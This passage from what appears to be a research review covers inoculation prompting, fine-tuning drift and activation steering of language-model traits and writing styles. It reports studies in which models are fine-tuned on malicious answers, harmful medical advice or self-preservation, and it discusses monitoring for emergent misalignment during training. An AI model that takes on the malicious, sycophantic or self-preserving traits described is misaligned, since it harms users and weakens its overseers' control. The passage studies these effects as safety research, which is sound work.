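In these tests, the neutral phrase preceded every request. When Riché and Warncke also left out that phrase, the fixed requests and the irrelevant statements suppressed both traits completely. The phrase has nothing to do with style, so what the models had learned depended quite closely on the form of the prompt.

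Each condition had only one training run, so some differences could be due to chance. The training answers were imperfect too. For example, when the prompt asked for playful answers in French, only about three quarters of them were in French.

The poetic and skeptical pair is also a favourable case for rephrasing. Riché and Warncke tested seven setups, including bad medical advice and insecure code. In five of them, a fixed request strongly reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait. Rephrasing usually brought back much of the unwanted trait along with the wanted one.

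### Did the styles overlap, or did the model learn the prompt?

If the poetic and skeptical styles overlap, a request for skepticism also makes the model a little more poetic. The model then assigns poetic answers a higher probability, so it learns less from training on them. That would explain why one instruction blocked the learning of both styles.

The rephrasings count against this explanation. All of them asked for skepticism, so they should have blocked the poetic style just as the fixed request did. Rephrasing doesn't seem to weaken inoculation in general, because the skeptical style mostly didn't return with the poetic one.

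The overlap would also have to be nearly complete, because the fixed request suppressed the poetic style almost entirely when no phrase preceded the test requests. In the made-up example from earlier, the directions for the two styles have a cosine of 0.64, so a request that moves the activations one unit toward skeptical moves them only 0.64 units toward poetic. The rest of the poetic style would still be surprising, and training would still teach it.

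Riché and Warncke propose a different explanation, which they call conditionalization. If the same sentence opens every training request, the model can fit the data by writing poetically only after that sentence. If the sentence is rephrased in thousands of ways, the model has no fixed wording to rely on, so it has to learn the poetic style more generally. Conditionalization also explains how opening every training request with a fact about bismuth could suppress the poetic style in requests without it.

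The evidence from irrelevant statements is mixed, however. In Riché and Warncke's version of the Spanish experiment, these statements strengthened both habits on everyday requests. Even for poetic and skeptical answers, the fact about bismuth seems to have had no effect in tests with the neutral phrase, since its point on their plot covers the points for ordinary training.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of what a prompt has to contain. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers written in capital letters. Without any protection, the model learned both traits almost completely. The table shows how much of each trait remained when they added various prompts during training.

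| Prompt during training | "Evil" trait remaining | Capitals remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed request for "evil" | 2% | 2% |
| One fixed request for capitals | 18% | 2% |
| Three requests for "evil", one chosen at random each time | 35% | 51% |
| Three requests for capitals, chosen the same way | 80% | 1% |
| A neutral instruction | 97% | 98% |
| A random fact | 96% | 101% |

A single request for either malice or capital letters blocked most of the other, even though the two traits have little in common. Joint suppression therefore doesn't require similar traits. The neutral and random prompts blocked almost nothing, so repeating an arbitrary sentence isn't enough. A plausible explanation is that a relevant request lets the model fit part of the data immediately, and the model then fits the rest most easily by attaching it to the same request. Riché and Warncke suggest a similar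 explanation.

The amount of joint suppression depends on the training settings and the length of training. When Grant and colleagues switched to the training settings of Tan and colleagues, a fixed request for capitals left 79% of the "evil" trait instead of 18%. With three requests for "evil", 9% of the capitals remained after one pass through the data and 51% after three passes. The poetic style might also have recovered with longer training.

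According to *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, some of the protection against broadly harmful behaviour persists even when the instruction is restored. If the model had learned the unwanted behaviour fully but only in the presence of the instruction, restoring it should bring all of the behaviour back. A tie to the prompt therefore explains only part of the protection. The model must also have learned less of the behaviour in the first place, as the account based on surprise predicts.

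### Activation measurements that could decide

To find out what happened to the poetic style, one could compute a poetic direction before training and measure how far the activations lie along it. For a prompt $t$, the change that training causes is

$$\Delta(t)=\big(\bar h_{\text{after}}(t)-\bar h_{\text{before}}(t)\big)\cdot v_{\text{poetic}} ,$$

where both averages use the same questions and the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The two explanations predict different results.

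| Measurement | If the styles overlap | If the model tied them to the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Movement toward poetic that the request for skepticism causes before training | Large | Small |
| Change from training, with the request present | Small | Large |
| Change from training, with the request absent | Small | Small |

The third measurement, the only one that corresponds to the published tests of style, can't distinguish between the explanations. An easier check would be to restore the original request for skepticism and see whether the answers also become poetic.

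Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, made a related measurement for capital letters. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on foreign-language answers in capitals. Every training example included a request for capitals. They then tried other system prompts, such as instructions to write announcements or to avoid capitals. For each prompt, they compared the activation just before the answer with the average activation in training.

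The more similar the activations were, the more often capitals returned, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.92 in the two models. Similarity in the prompts' wording didn't predict how often capitals returned (correlations of −0.24 and −0.19), probably because a prompt that forbids capitals is worded much like one that requests them.

The result is consistent with capitals being tied to the training prompt, but part of it may be ordinary instruction-following. A request for capitals would make a model use them even without fine-tuning, and the request would naturally produce activations like those of the training prompt. A fairer test would subtract how often the model used capitals under each prompt before fine-tuning. Prompts that don't ask for capitals are the most informative.

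Grant and colleagues calculated the direction in which training would move the activation at each token, then took its cosine with the "evil" direction. The average cosine was 0.0122 without a protective prompt, 0.0023 with prompts requesting "evil" and 0.0145 with neutral prompts. One could run the same test on poetic and skeptical answers before any fine-tuning. If requesting skepticism greatly reduced the cosine with the poetic direction, that would support overlap between the two styles.

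When Grant and colleagues removed the push along the "evil" direction throughout training, however, the model still scored 89.6 out of 100 for "evil", compared with 90.0 after normal training. The model evidently learned the trait in other ways.

Entanglement in learning can also be asymmetric. Grant and colleagues added a trait's direction to the activations during training, as Anthropic had done, to keep the model from learning a different trait. At the same strength, adding the "evil" direction cut the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2, while adding the sycophantic direction cut the "evil" score only from 91.7 to 81.4. The two directions were about equally long, so the cosine between them, which is the same in both orders, can't explain the difference.

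### A few examples of one style alone

A small number of cleaner examples can help a model separate two traits. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested this on six pairs of traits. In one pair, the answers were confident and written in a poetic style, and confidence was the trait to keep. This is close to the running example because confidence is roughly the opposite of skepticism.

In each pair, 5% of the training answers had only the wanted trait. Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated these until they made up a quarter of the training, and gave them varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait. The other answers kept the inoculation prompt. On average, the models learned more of the wanted trait than with ordinary inoculation, and the unwanted trait appeared less often in all six pairs.

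A model can learn confidence without much poetry even when most of its confident examples are poetic. A few hundred or a few thousand examples, depending on the size of the training set, are enough to overcome any overlap between the two styles. This doesn't show that the directions for the two styles are far apart, because the model learns the separation directly from the repeated examples.

The wording of prompts also mattered. In a version without the repetition, giving all the clean answers the same helpful-assistant prompt led to more unwanted poetry than inoculating every example. Varied prompts led to less unwanted poetry than the single prompt.

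For the pair of French and capitals, Dymkiewicz and colleagues also replaced the clean French answers with answers that had neither trait. The model then used hardly more French than before training, although most of its training answers were still in French. The replacement answers may have taught the model to avoid French under ordinary prompts, but the result also fits the idea that the model tied French to the inoculation prompt.

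### Traits that nobody trained

Fine-tuning can change traits that don't appear in the training data. In the three pairs that involved harmful advice, Dymkiewicz and colleagues asked the models unrelated questions and counted broadly harmful answers. Their method produced fewer of these answers than ordinary inoculation did.

Using the inoculation prompt only on the examples that need it can have a similar benefit. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is trained on answers that are all in capitals and half of them are malicious, it also becomes more sycophantic and more prone to making things up. Adding a prompt that asks for malice to only the malicious half suppresses these side effects about as well as adding it to every example, and the model keeps more of the capitals. When the harmless habit is citing sources instead, using the prompt selectively has almost no advantage.

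Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test for styles, which would involve training a model on poetic and skeptical answers, blocking the skepticism, and checking whether the model had become more playful. Even if it had, that wouldn't necessarily mean that poetic and playful styles are linked, because fine-tuning also changes models in ways that have little to do with what they were meant to learn.

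### The drift that fine-tuned models share

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured these common changes. In an early version of their study, they fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on answers showing a different trait, such as cooperation or self-preservation. They then gave every copy the same 50 neutral prompts and calculated how far its average activation at layer 31 had moved from the original model's.

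All 276 cosines between these 24 shifts were positive, from 0.09 to 0.84. The copies shared a drift that made up 52% of the length of each shift. If the shifts had nothing else in common, this drift would produce cosines of about 0.52 × 0.52 = 0.27.

Hunter and colleagues then removed the drift and compared traits that should be opposites according to the models' behaviour. The fine-tuning shifts for these traits were no more opposed than those for random pairs (p = 0.68). The test is limited because the supposed opposites include caring about people and acquiring resources, which many people do together. Still, the angle between two fine-tuning shifts is poor evidence of whether the traits conflict in behaviour.

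The drift also appears in models' behavior. In the main study, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned three newer models for 24 traits. To predict how training for one trait would change a second, they averaged the effects on the second trait of training for each of the others. This prediction ignores which trait the model was trained for, yet it had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the actual changes. Using the effect of training for the second trait on the first as the prediction gave a correlation of only 0.18, so cross-effects from fine-tuning are far from symmetric.

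In the chat model Qwen3.5-9B, the drift was toward the version from before post-training, and it correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the two versions across the 24 traits. Fine-tuning a chat assistant on almost anything may therefore undo some of its usual manner. If so, playful and poetic training would have a common effect even if the two styles were unrelated.

This can't explain the drift in the 24 copies, which started from a model without post-training. The copies may all have learned to answer questions like an assistant, or to imitate whichever model wrote their training answers. Hunter and colleagues found some evidence of imitation when they fine-tuned a Llama model on ordinary answers from other models. With answers from Qwen3-8B, the changes in Llama's traits correlated at 0.90 with the differences between Qwen and the original Llama. The correlation was 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini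 and no better than chance for a Nemotron model.

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, from harmful medical advice to ordinary mathematics. Before training, they computed directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and sycophancy. They then measured how far fine-tuning moved the activations along each direction. A single combination of the seven traits accounted for 78.6% of the variance in these shifts among the 48 runs.

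The overlap between the trait directions doesn't explain the drift, though it could produce a dominant combination by itself. Even if the activations were equally likely to shift in every direction, the covariance of the seven measurements would be proportional to the directions' Gram matrix, and its largest eigenvalue would dominate. To correct for this, Nghiem and colleagues whitened the measurements by that matrix. With completely undirected drift and many runs, each of the seven axes would then hold one seventh of the variance, or 14%. The main axis held 67.2% to 98.3%. A single axis also held 36.9% to 77.9% of the variance in the activations themselves, before any projection onto traits.

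Harmful and harmless training often moved the models in the same direction. In the Llama and Gemma models, training on mathematics and training on bad medical advice shifted the activations in almost the same direction and differed mainly in how far. Distance alone was not always a reliable sign of misalignment either. Two Llama runs drifted about equally far along the main axis, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%, a difference that could be detected using the full set of seven measurements.

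The sensible control for playful and poetic writing is another copy of the model, fine-tuned on plain answers to the same questions by the same writer. Subtracting its shift from the playful and poetic shifts should remove most of the drift they have in common. Each style should have its own control copy, so that the two results don't share the control's random errors.

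## Methods for separating styles, and what they cost

Researchers can steer a model toward one style with less leakage into others, but doing so usually weakens the style, removes part of it, or makes the text less coherent. The simplest method subtracts one style direction from another. Other methods correct all the directions together, rotate the activations, or train each new direction while steering along the earlier ones. Nobody has published a test of these methods on playful, poetic and skeptical writing. In tests on other styles and traits, steering toward two at once was difficult, and steering toward four rarely worked.

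### Three kinds of separation

Playful and poetic could be separate in three senses.

- Reading: the activations show how playful a text is, whether or not it is also poetic.
- Inducing: steering makes answers more playful without making them more or less poetic.
- Combining: steering makes an answer both playful and poetic, with each style as strong as it would be alone.

Detecting a style in the model's representations is the least demanding task. As long as the playful and poetic directions aren't parallel, some direction at right angles to the poetic one still tracks playfulness, but the measurement gets noisier as the two directions get closer.

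A direction that detects a style well may work poorly for inducing it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions that Pan and colleagues got from classifiers had cosine similarities of only 0.01 to 0.09 with the contrast directions for the same values. But in a smaller Llama model, the classifier directions steered about as selectively as the uncorrected contrast directions, so Pan and colleagues' description of them as "causally inert" seems too strong.

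Overlap between two styles makes it harder to induce one alone but easier to induce both together. For example, the made-up directions for playful and poetic have a cosine of 0.64. Moving the activation 1 unit along playful and not at all along poetic takes a push of length 1.30, compared with 1 if the directions were at right angles. Moving it 1 unit along both takes a push of 1.10, compared with 1.41 at right angles. Opposed styles are harder to combine. With the cosine of −0.45 that Ghasemi and colleagues found between concise and expert, moving 1 unit along both would take a push of 1.91.

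### Subtracting one style from another

To orthogonalise two directions, one keeps the first and removes from the second whatever lies along it:

$$v_2^{\perp}=v_2-(v_2\cdot\hat v_1)\,\hat v_1 ,$$

where $\hat v_1$ is $v_1$ scaled to length 1. A third direction then loses its components along both of the others, and so on. In the example, $v_i=0.8\,c+0.6\,p_i$, where $c$ is the axis that all three styles share. The result for each style depends on its place in the order.

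| Place in the order | Length left | Component along $c$ after rescaling to length 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Third | 0.71 | 0.25 |

The first style keeps all of the common axis $c$, and the later ones lose most of it. If $c$ is departure from the plain register, that departure becomes part of whichever style comes first, and the styles themselves give no basis for choosing the order. If playful comes first, its direction doesn't change, so steering along it still moves the activation 0.64 units along the original poetic direction.

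Bhandari and colleagues tried making all five of their personality directions perpendicular and reported a "substantial drop in steering efficacy", without giving a figure. Their published cosines imply that removing the openness direction's components along the other four trait directions leaves about 65% of its length.

They also orthogonalised just agreeableness and openness, and the results again dropped significantly. This is more surprising, because those two directions have a cosine of 0.37, so removing the overlap leaves 93% of the length. Either the small component they removed had a large effect or the drop had some other cause. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that traits share structure that the model needs for coherent text, and that removing it pushes the activations outside their normal range. They eventually orthogonalised only pairs with cosines above 0.5. In their main model,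 only two of the ten pairs qualify, even if we ignore signs.

### Correcting all the directions at once

The inverse of the Gram matrix treats every style alike, so no order is needed. Let $w_j$ be the movement wanted along direction $j$, and let $\alpha_j$ be the amount of that direction to add. Because the directions overlap, adding them in amounts $\alpha$ moves the activation by $G\alpha$ along them. The right amounts are therefore

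$$\alpha=G^{-1}w .$$

To raise playful alone, set $w=(1,0,0)$. The weights come out at about (2.00, −0.78, −0.78), so the push contains twice the playful direction minus a good deal of poetic and skeptical:

$$2.00\,v_1-0.78\,v_2-0.78\,v_3\approx 0.35\,c+1.20\,p_1-0.47\,p_2-0.47\,p_3 .$$

This push is 1.41 times as long as the original playful direction. After rescaling to length 1, its component along the common axis is about 0.25, down from 0.80. The movement along poetic is zero only because the remaining push along $c$, which contributes +0.28, cancels the −0.28 from the push away from whatever is specific to poetic.

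Whether the result is still playful depends on what $c$ stands for. If $c$ is only extra length, the correction gives a cleaner playful direction. If $c$ is departure from the plain register, the model may produce jokes in a plain tone, or no recognisable jokes. If $p_2$ is imagery, its negative term may also leave the answer with less imagery than an unsteered one. In the tests on Reddit authors, directions without their shared component had very little effect at the usual strengths, which is a reason for caution.

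The correction also requires a longer push as the styles get closer. If all three cosines were 0.9, the push would be 2.6 times as long as the original direction, and errors in estimating the directions would grow accordingly. If a developer wants all three styles equally, the correction multiplies every weight by 0.44, which changes only the strength of the push.

Pan and colleagues tested this correction on their four values, using Llama-3.2-3B's answers about climate change. They steered toward one value at a time, and a judge compared each steered answer with an unsteered one on all four. Their main measure, the net steering effect, is the steered answers' win rate on the target value minus their average win rate on the other three.

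| | Wins on the target value | Wins on the other values | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| Corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |

Most of the gain comes from the other values, which fell well below 50%, the level that would mean no change. The measure counts this drop as an improvement, even though the other values were suppressed rather than left unchanged. The negative terms in the push may be responsible, or the 256-token limit may have left less room for other values once an answer emphasised one.

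The gain was also uneven. The net effect was 23.2 points for social justice but only 2.7 for the ethics of the future, where steered answers won just 48.8% of the comparisons on the target value. Pan and colleagues note that the correction can't supply a signal the original direction lacks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the net effect rose only from 1.0 to 3.4 points. But when the number of values grew to eight or ten, corrected steering kept a positive net effect of 9.0 and 6.7 points, respectively, while uncorrected steering raised other values more than the target.

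### Setting the level of a style

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation, however playful the text already is. Ogasawara and colleagues instead measure where an activation lies along a direction and move it to a chosen level. When two styles overlap, this creates a new problem, because the result depends on which style is set first. In the example, setting playful to 1 and then poetic to 1, starting from a plain answer, leaves playful at 1.23 because the second step also moves the activation along the playful direction.

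To avoid this, they change the coordinates so that each style has its own axis. A purely poetic activation then scores 0 on playful instead of 0.64, and the two steps give the same result in either order.

This change of coordinates uses the same algebra as the inverse Gram matrix, but for the opposite purpose. Ogasawara and colleagues correct their measurement of each style but still steer along the original directions, while Pan and colleagues correct the steering. Setting both playful and poetic to 1 means adding $v_1+v_2$ in Ogasawara's method, but only $0.61\,(v_1+v_2)$ in Pan's. The methods rest on different assumptions about whether a purely poetic text is already partly playful, and geometry can't show which is right.

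Ogasawara and colleagues tested pairs of traits such as seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems, mostly in Llama 2 7B Chat. They measured how much the score for one trait varied as they changed the strength of the other. For highly correlated pairs, the average variation fell from 1.51 with ordinary steering to 0.83 with the new coordinates.

Without the new coordinates, setting levels gave 0.98 for the trait that was set first and 0.36 for the one set second, an average of 0.67. So the new coordinates removed the dependence on order but did not reduce overall interference.

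The same method only partly separated warmth from sycophancy. Steering away from sycophancy cut the warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding warmth in the ordinary way raised it to 30.0, and the new method raised it to 43.0. The activations for warm, honest text lay almost entirely outside the region the method would search, so better coordinates may not be enough to separate the two.

### Rotating activations within a shared space

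ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, rotates activations toward several styles at once:

1. For each style, compute the difference of means and a second axis that captures the largest remaining variation between the matched texts.
2. Build a set of perpendicular axes that spans all of these directions.
3. At each token, check whether the activation points against any of the wanted styles. A style that already points the right way needs no correction.
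4. Add the directions of the styles that do need correction, giving more weight to those the activation opposes most.
5. Rotate the part of the activation inside the shared space until it faces this target, keeping its length, and leave the rest unchanged.

An optional final step adds a small push in the wanted directions.

The axes of ORBIT's shared space are perpendicular, but the styles in it still overlap. If only the playful style needs correction, ORBIT targets the original playful direction, including the whole component it shares with other styles. ORBIT is therefore mainly a way to combine styles, and its main tests measure only the styles the researchers wanted.

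| Number of tones steered at once | Unsteered | Adding the vectors | ORBIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 3.80 | 5.75 | 6.11 |
| Two | 5.06 | 5.72 | 5.94 |
| Three | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.79 |

These are average scores out of 10 for the wanted tones in Llama-3.2-3B. The gain over the unsteered model shrinks from 2.31 points with one tone to 0.57 with three. This comparison is rough because the unsteered scores differ between rows, when they should be about the same because every tone appears equally often in each row.

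With three tones, adding the vectors scored slightly higher than ORBIT in the two larger models. ORBIT was better at raising all the wanted tones together, though only barely with three tones in the smallest model. Its lead was clearer on traits such as humour, empathy and deception. With three of these traits in the smallest model, ORBIT raised the average from 1.92 to 3.75, while adding the vectors raised it to 2.33.

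It is hard to say how much of this comes from rotation. ORBIT keeps the length of the activation fixed, so it can steer at every layer, which ordinary addition can't do without damaging the text. Rotation alone also had limited effects when an activation contained little of the wanted style, and the best results needed the added push.

### Training each direction on steered activations

Directions for different styles often work best at different layers. Steering at an early layer changes the activations at every later one, so a direction computed from unsteered activations may no longer fit them. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) address this by training the directions in sequence. They train a classifier to distinguish high from low levels of the first trait and use its weights as a steering direction.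 They then train the second classifier on a mixture of unsteered activations and activations steered along the first direction by random amounts, and repeat the process for later traits.

The random steering makes position along the earlier direction an unreliable clue, so the later classifier relies on it less. Suppose that playful comes first, that the random steering has variance $\sigma^2$, and that the activations otherwise vary equally in all directions with variance 1. The best linear classifier for poetic then uses the direction

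$$v_2-\frac{0.64\,\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}\,v_1 .$$

Sequential training gives the original poetic direction when there is no steering, and approaches the result of subtracting playful from poetic when steering is very strong. It is therefore a softer form of subtraction that also works across layers, but its result still depends on the order of the styles.

Hoppe and colleagues used the method to make Llama-3-8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at the same time. The trait scores run from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how surprising the text is to a language model, and a large rise usually means less coherent text.

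| | Perplexity | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 9.95 | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| Directions trained separately | 27.16 | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 |
| Directions trained in sequence | 14.54 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 2.62 |
| In sequence, at random layers | 14.79 | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 |

Training in sequence moved all three traits much further with much less damage. The choice of layers was just as important, because the same training at random layers hardly moved the traits and even lowered extraversion. However, the method raised perplexity by 46%, and the maximum usable strength for each trait falls as more traits are active.

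### Steering toward two or four styles

The widest test of combinations on writing style had less encouraging results. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) computed vectors for 36 writing preferences in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The preferences included similes, imagery, rhyme, sarcasm and an inquisitive manner, which are closer to playful, poetic and skeptical styles than the traits in most other studies.

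Some of these vectors worked poorly even when used alone. Formal tone, informal tone and rhetorical questions were among the ten most effective in both models, while rhyme and conditional expressions were among the ten least effective. A poetic direction that depended on rhyme could therefore fail even without a second style.

Subbiah and colleagues compared several ways of combining the vectors for pairs of styles. The table shows how far the average expression of the two styles, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell compared with steering toward each alone.

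| Method | Loss of expression, Qwen and Llama | Coherence, Qwen and Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract one direction from the other | 28.5 and 15.7 | 36.8 and 56.0 |
| Steer at different layers | 26.6 and 18.9 | 40.5 and 47.7 |
| Average the vectors at their tuned strengths | 29.9 and 19.9 | 47.9 and 65.0 |
| Average vectors of equal length, layer 16 | 40.1 and 25.7 | 97.0 and 94.5 |
| Average vectors of equal length, layer 20 | 20.1 and 22.7 | 75.9 and 87.6 |

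Every method weakened the styles. Subtraction lost the least in Llama, but it left both models' text below 75, the level that Subbiah and colleagues count as coherent. Only the vectors of equal length stayed above that level in both models. (Steering a few attention heads instead of the whole residual stream may preserve coherence better, but it doesn't by itself separate personas that use the same heads.)

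In tests with four styles on emails and summaries, most methods produced text that showed the styles barely or not at all. Part of this loss comes from averaging rather than overlap, because a method that averages the vectors gives each style half as much weight in a group of four as in a pair. With vectors of equal length, the text became more coherent as styles were added, as one would expect if each style were applied more weakly. Subbiah and colleagues note that the strength would need retuning for each number of styles.

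The outcome also depends on which traits are in the pair. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered Qwen3-8B toward all 171 pairs of 19 traits, including humorous, sarcastic and hyperbolic. They sorted the pairs by comparing each trait's score with the highest it reached alone:

- Constructive (64 pairs): both traits scored at least 50 out of 100, and neither lost more than 20 points.
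- Dominant (67 pairs): one trait scored at least 50, while the other lost more than 20 points.
- Destructive (40 pairs): both traits lost more than 20 points.

All 40 destructive pairs combined two traits that the model hardly shows unless steered. Of the 120 pairs that combined two such traits, a third were destructive and only 35 were constructive.

The default traits had an advantage, since they score highly even without their vectors. The model also received both vectors at the highest strength used for either alone, so some pairs may have failed because the combined steering was too strong. A useful control would replace the second vector with a random one of the same length. Chat assistants don't normally write playful, poetic or skeptical prose, so pairs of these styles probably belong to the riskier group.

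### Asking for both styles in words

A developer can also ask for two styles in the prompt. On the climate questions, telling the model which value to emphasise gave a net effect of 16.9 points, which was not statistically significantly different from the 14.0 points for corrected steering. Combining the two methods, with the steering strength adjusted, gave 27.7 points. Prompts and directions may therefore work partly in different ways, although the prompt's effect varied by a factor of two depending on its wording.

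Cho and colleagues used prompts and steering to repair five of the side effects they had found. When a request for one style suppressed another, they either asked for both styles, or kept the original request and steered the model toward the suppressed one. The table shows how often the answers beat neutral ones on each style, where 0.50 means no effect.

| Requested style and suppressed style | Requested: before, both in prompt, steering | Suppressed: before, both in prompt, steering |
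| --- | --- | --- |
| Concise and expert | 0.81, 0.48, 0.37 | 0.28, 0.71, 0.66 |
| Efficient and helpful | 0.53, 0.39, 0.32 | 0.29, 0.95, 0.94 |
| Curious and empathetic | 0.82, 0.93, 0.94 | 0.44, 0.88, 0.82 |
| Engaging and impartial | 0.98, 0.99, 0.95 | 0.30, 0.48, 0.47 |
| Polite and efficient | 0.70, 0.98, 0.96 | 0.44, 0.64, 0.46 |

The answers regained expertise but were no longer concise. Adding "concise" to a prompt that already asked for expertise had no measurable effect, since the scores with and without it were almost identical, at 0.48 for concise and 0.71 for expert. Reversing the order of the two words in the prompts didn't remove the trade-offs.

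In the last three pairs, however, the requested style survived or became stronger. For example, asking only for efficiency lowered politeness to 0.22, while asking for both raised it to 0.98. No method that adds up separate effects would predict this. The five pairs aren't typical, since Cho and colleagues chose them for their strong side effects, but they show that two styles can be compatible even when asking for one has a side effect on the other.

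### Failed methods and overlapping meanings

Cho and colleagues suggest that an expert answer needs a minimum length. If they are right, no method can make an answer both as short as possible and as expert as possible, because the two goals conflict by definition. But if the judge rated answers as more expert just because they were longer, the methods worked better than their scores indicate.

To distinguish these explanations, researchers can ask experts to write very short answers and have other experts rate them without knowing how they were written. If the raters find the answers expert but the model judge does not, the judge's scoring is wrong. If the judge also scores them as expert, the combination is possible, and the problem is in the model or the method. If a prompt can then get the model to produce such answers, the steering directions are the likely problem. If even experts can't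 write them, the two styles limit each other.

Playful and poetic writing are easy to separate, as puns and plain haiku show, so a method that can't induce one style without the other has failed. Skepticism can't be separated from weaker commitment in the same way, because doubting a claim means committing to it less. If the skeptical and poetic directions overlap because both contain weaker commitment, removing that component from the skeptical direction would make the text less skeptical. The model might still write "How would you check, though?" but then state the answer as a fact.

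Two styles can also be compatible in general but hard to combine in a short answer. A writer can be both doubtful and lyrical over three stanzas, but in thirty words about cats, each image leaves less room for objections. Tests of combination should therefore allow longer answers and report results by length.

### Sparse features, style embeddings and matched examples

A developer could also use sparse autoencoders to strengthen only the features specific to playfulness, without changing the shared ones. Few of the features studied in Gemma-3-4B affected both literary devices and tone, which suggests that this could work.

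A sparse autoencoder learns its features from activations without style labels. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves that no method can be guaranteed to identify the underlying factors that produced unlabelled examples without assumptions about both the model and the data.

Suppose that every text has a playful score $a$ and a poetic score $b$, which are independent and follow the same normal distribution with mean zero. Now define

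$$s=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad d=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

These new scores are also independent and follow the same distribution. Writers would produce the same texts, equally often, if they chose $s$ and $d$ instead of $a$ and $b$. A representation that separates playful from poetic mixes $s$ with $d$, and vice versa, so we can't tell which pair writers chose, even from unlimited text. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) concludes that separation needs either some form of supervision or built-in assumptions that favour one solution.

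Separation may still be possible in practice despite the theorem, because real texts have structure that a method can use. Sparse autoencoders assume that only a few features are active at once. If most styled texts are playful or poetic but not both, they cluster along the $a$ and $b$ axes, so those axes fit better. If writers usually mix the two styles, the assumption helps much less, and the autoencoder may learn one feature for the mixture.

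Matched examples provide the missing information. Two answers that differ only in playfulness give the direction for playfulness, so the theorem doesn't apply to directions computed from such pairs. *StyleDistance* (2024) applies the same idea to style embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's style. The embedding model learned from near-exact paraphrases that a language model wrote with controlled differences in style. The embeddings captured style well and generalised to style features that weren't in the training examples.

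Such embeddings measure style in finished text but don't control how a model writes. Researchers could still use them to check the model judges in steering experiments. The embeddings also depend on the quality of the paraphrases. If every playful paraphrase contains a metaphor, the embedding model may not learn to distinguish playfulness from metaphor.

For the running example, a better set of matched texts would have eight answers to each question, one for each combination of the playful, poetic and skeptical styles, from none of them to all three. The playful direction would be the average representation of the four playful answers minus that of the other four. Each group includes two poetic answers and two skeptical ones, so the effects of those styles should cancel.

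This design would also show whether the common axis $c$ is a departure from the plain register that happens once per text, however many styles the text has, or whether each style adds its own share of $c$. If it happens once, adding playfulness to a poetic answer adds no more $c$. Only one of the four comparisons then contains $c$, so the playful direction becomes $0.2\,c+0.6\,p_1$ and the cosine between any two styles falls from 0.64 to 0.10. If each style adds its own share, the cosine stays at 0.64, and removing $c$ would remove part of every style.
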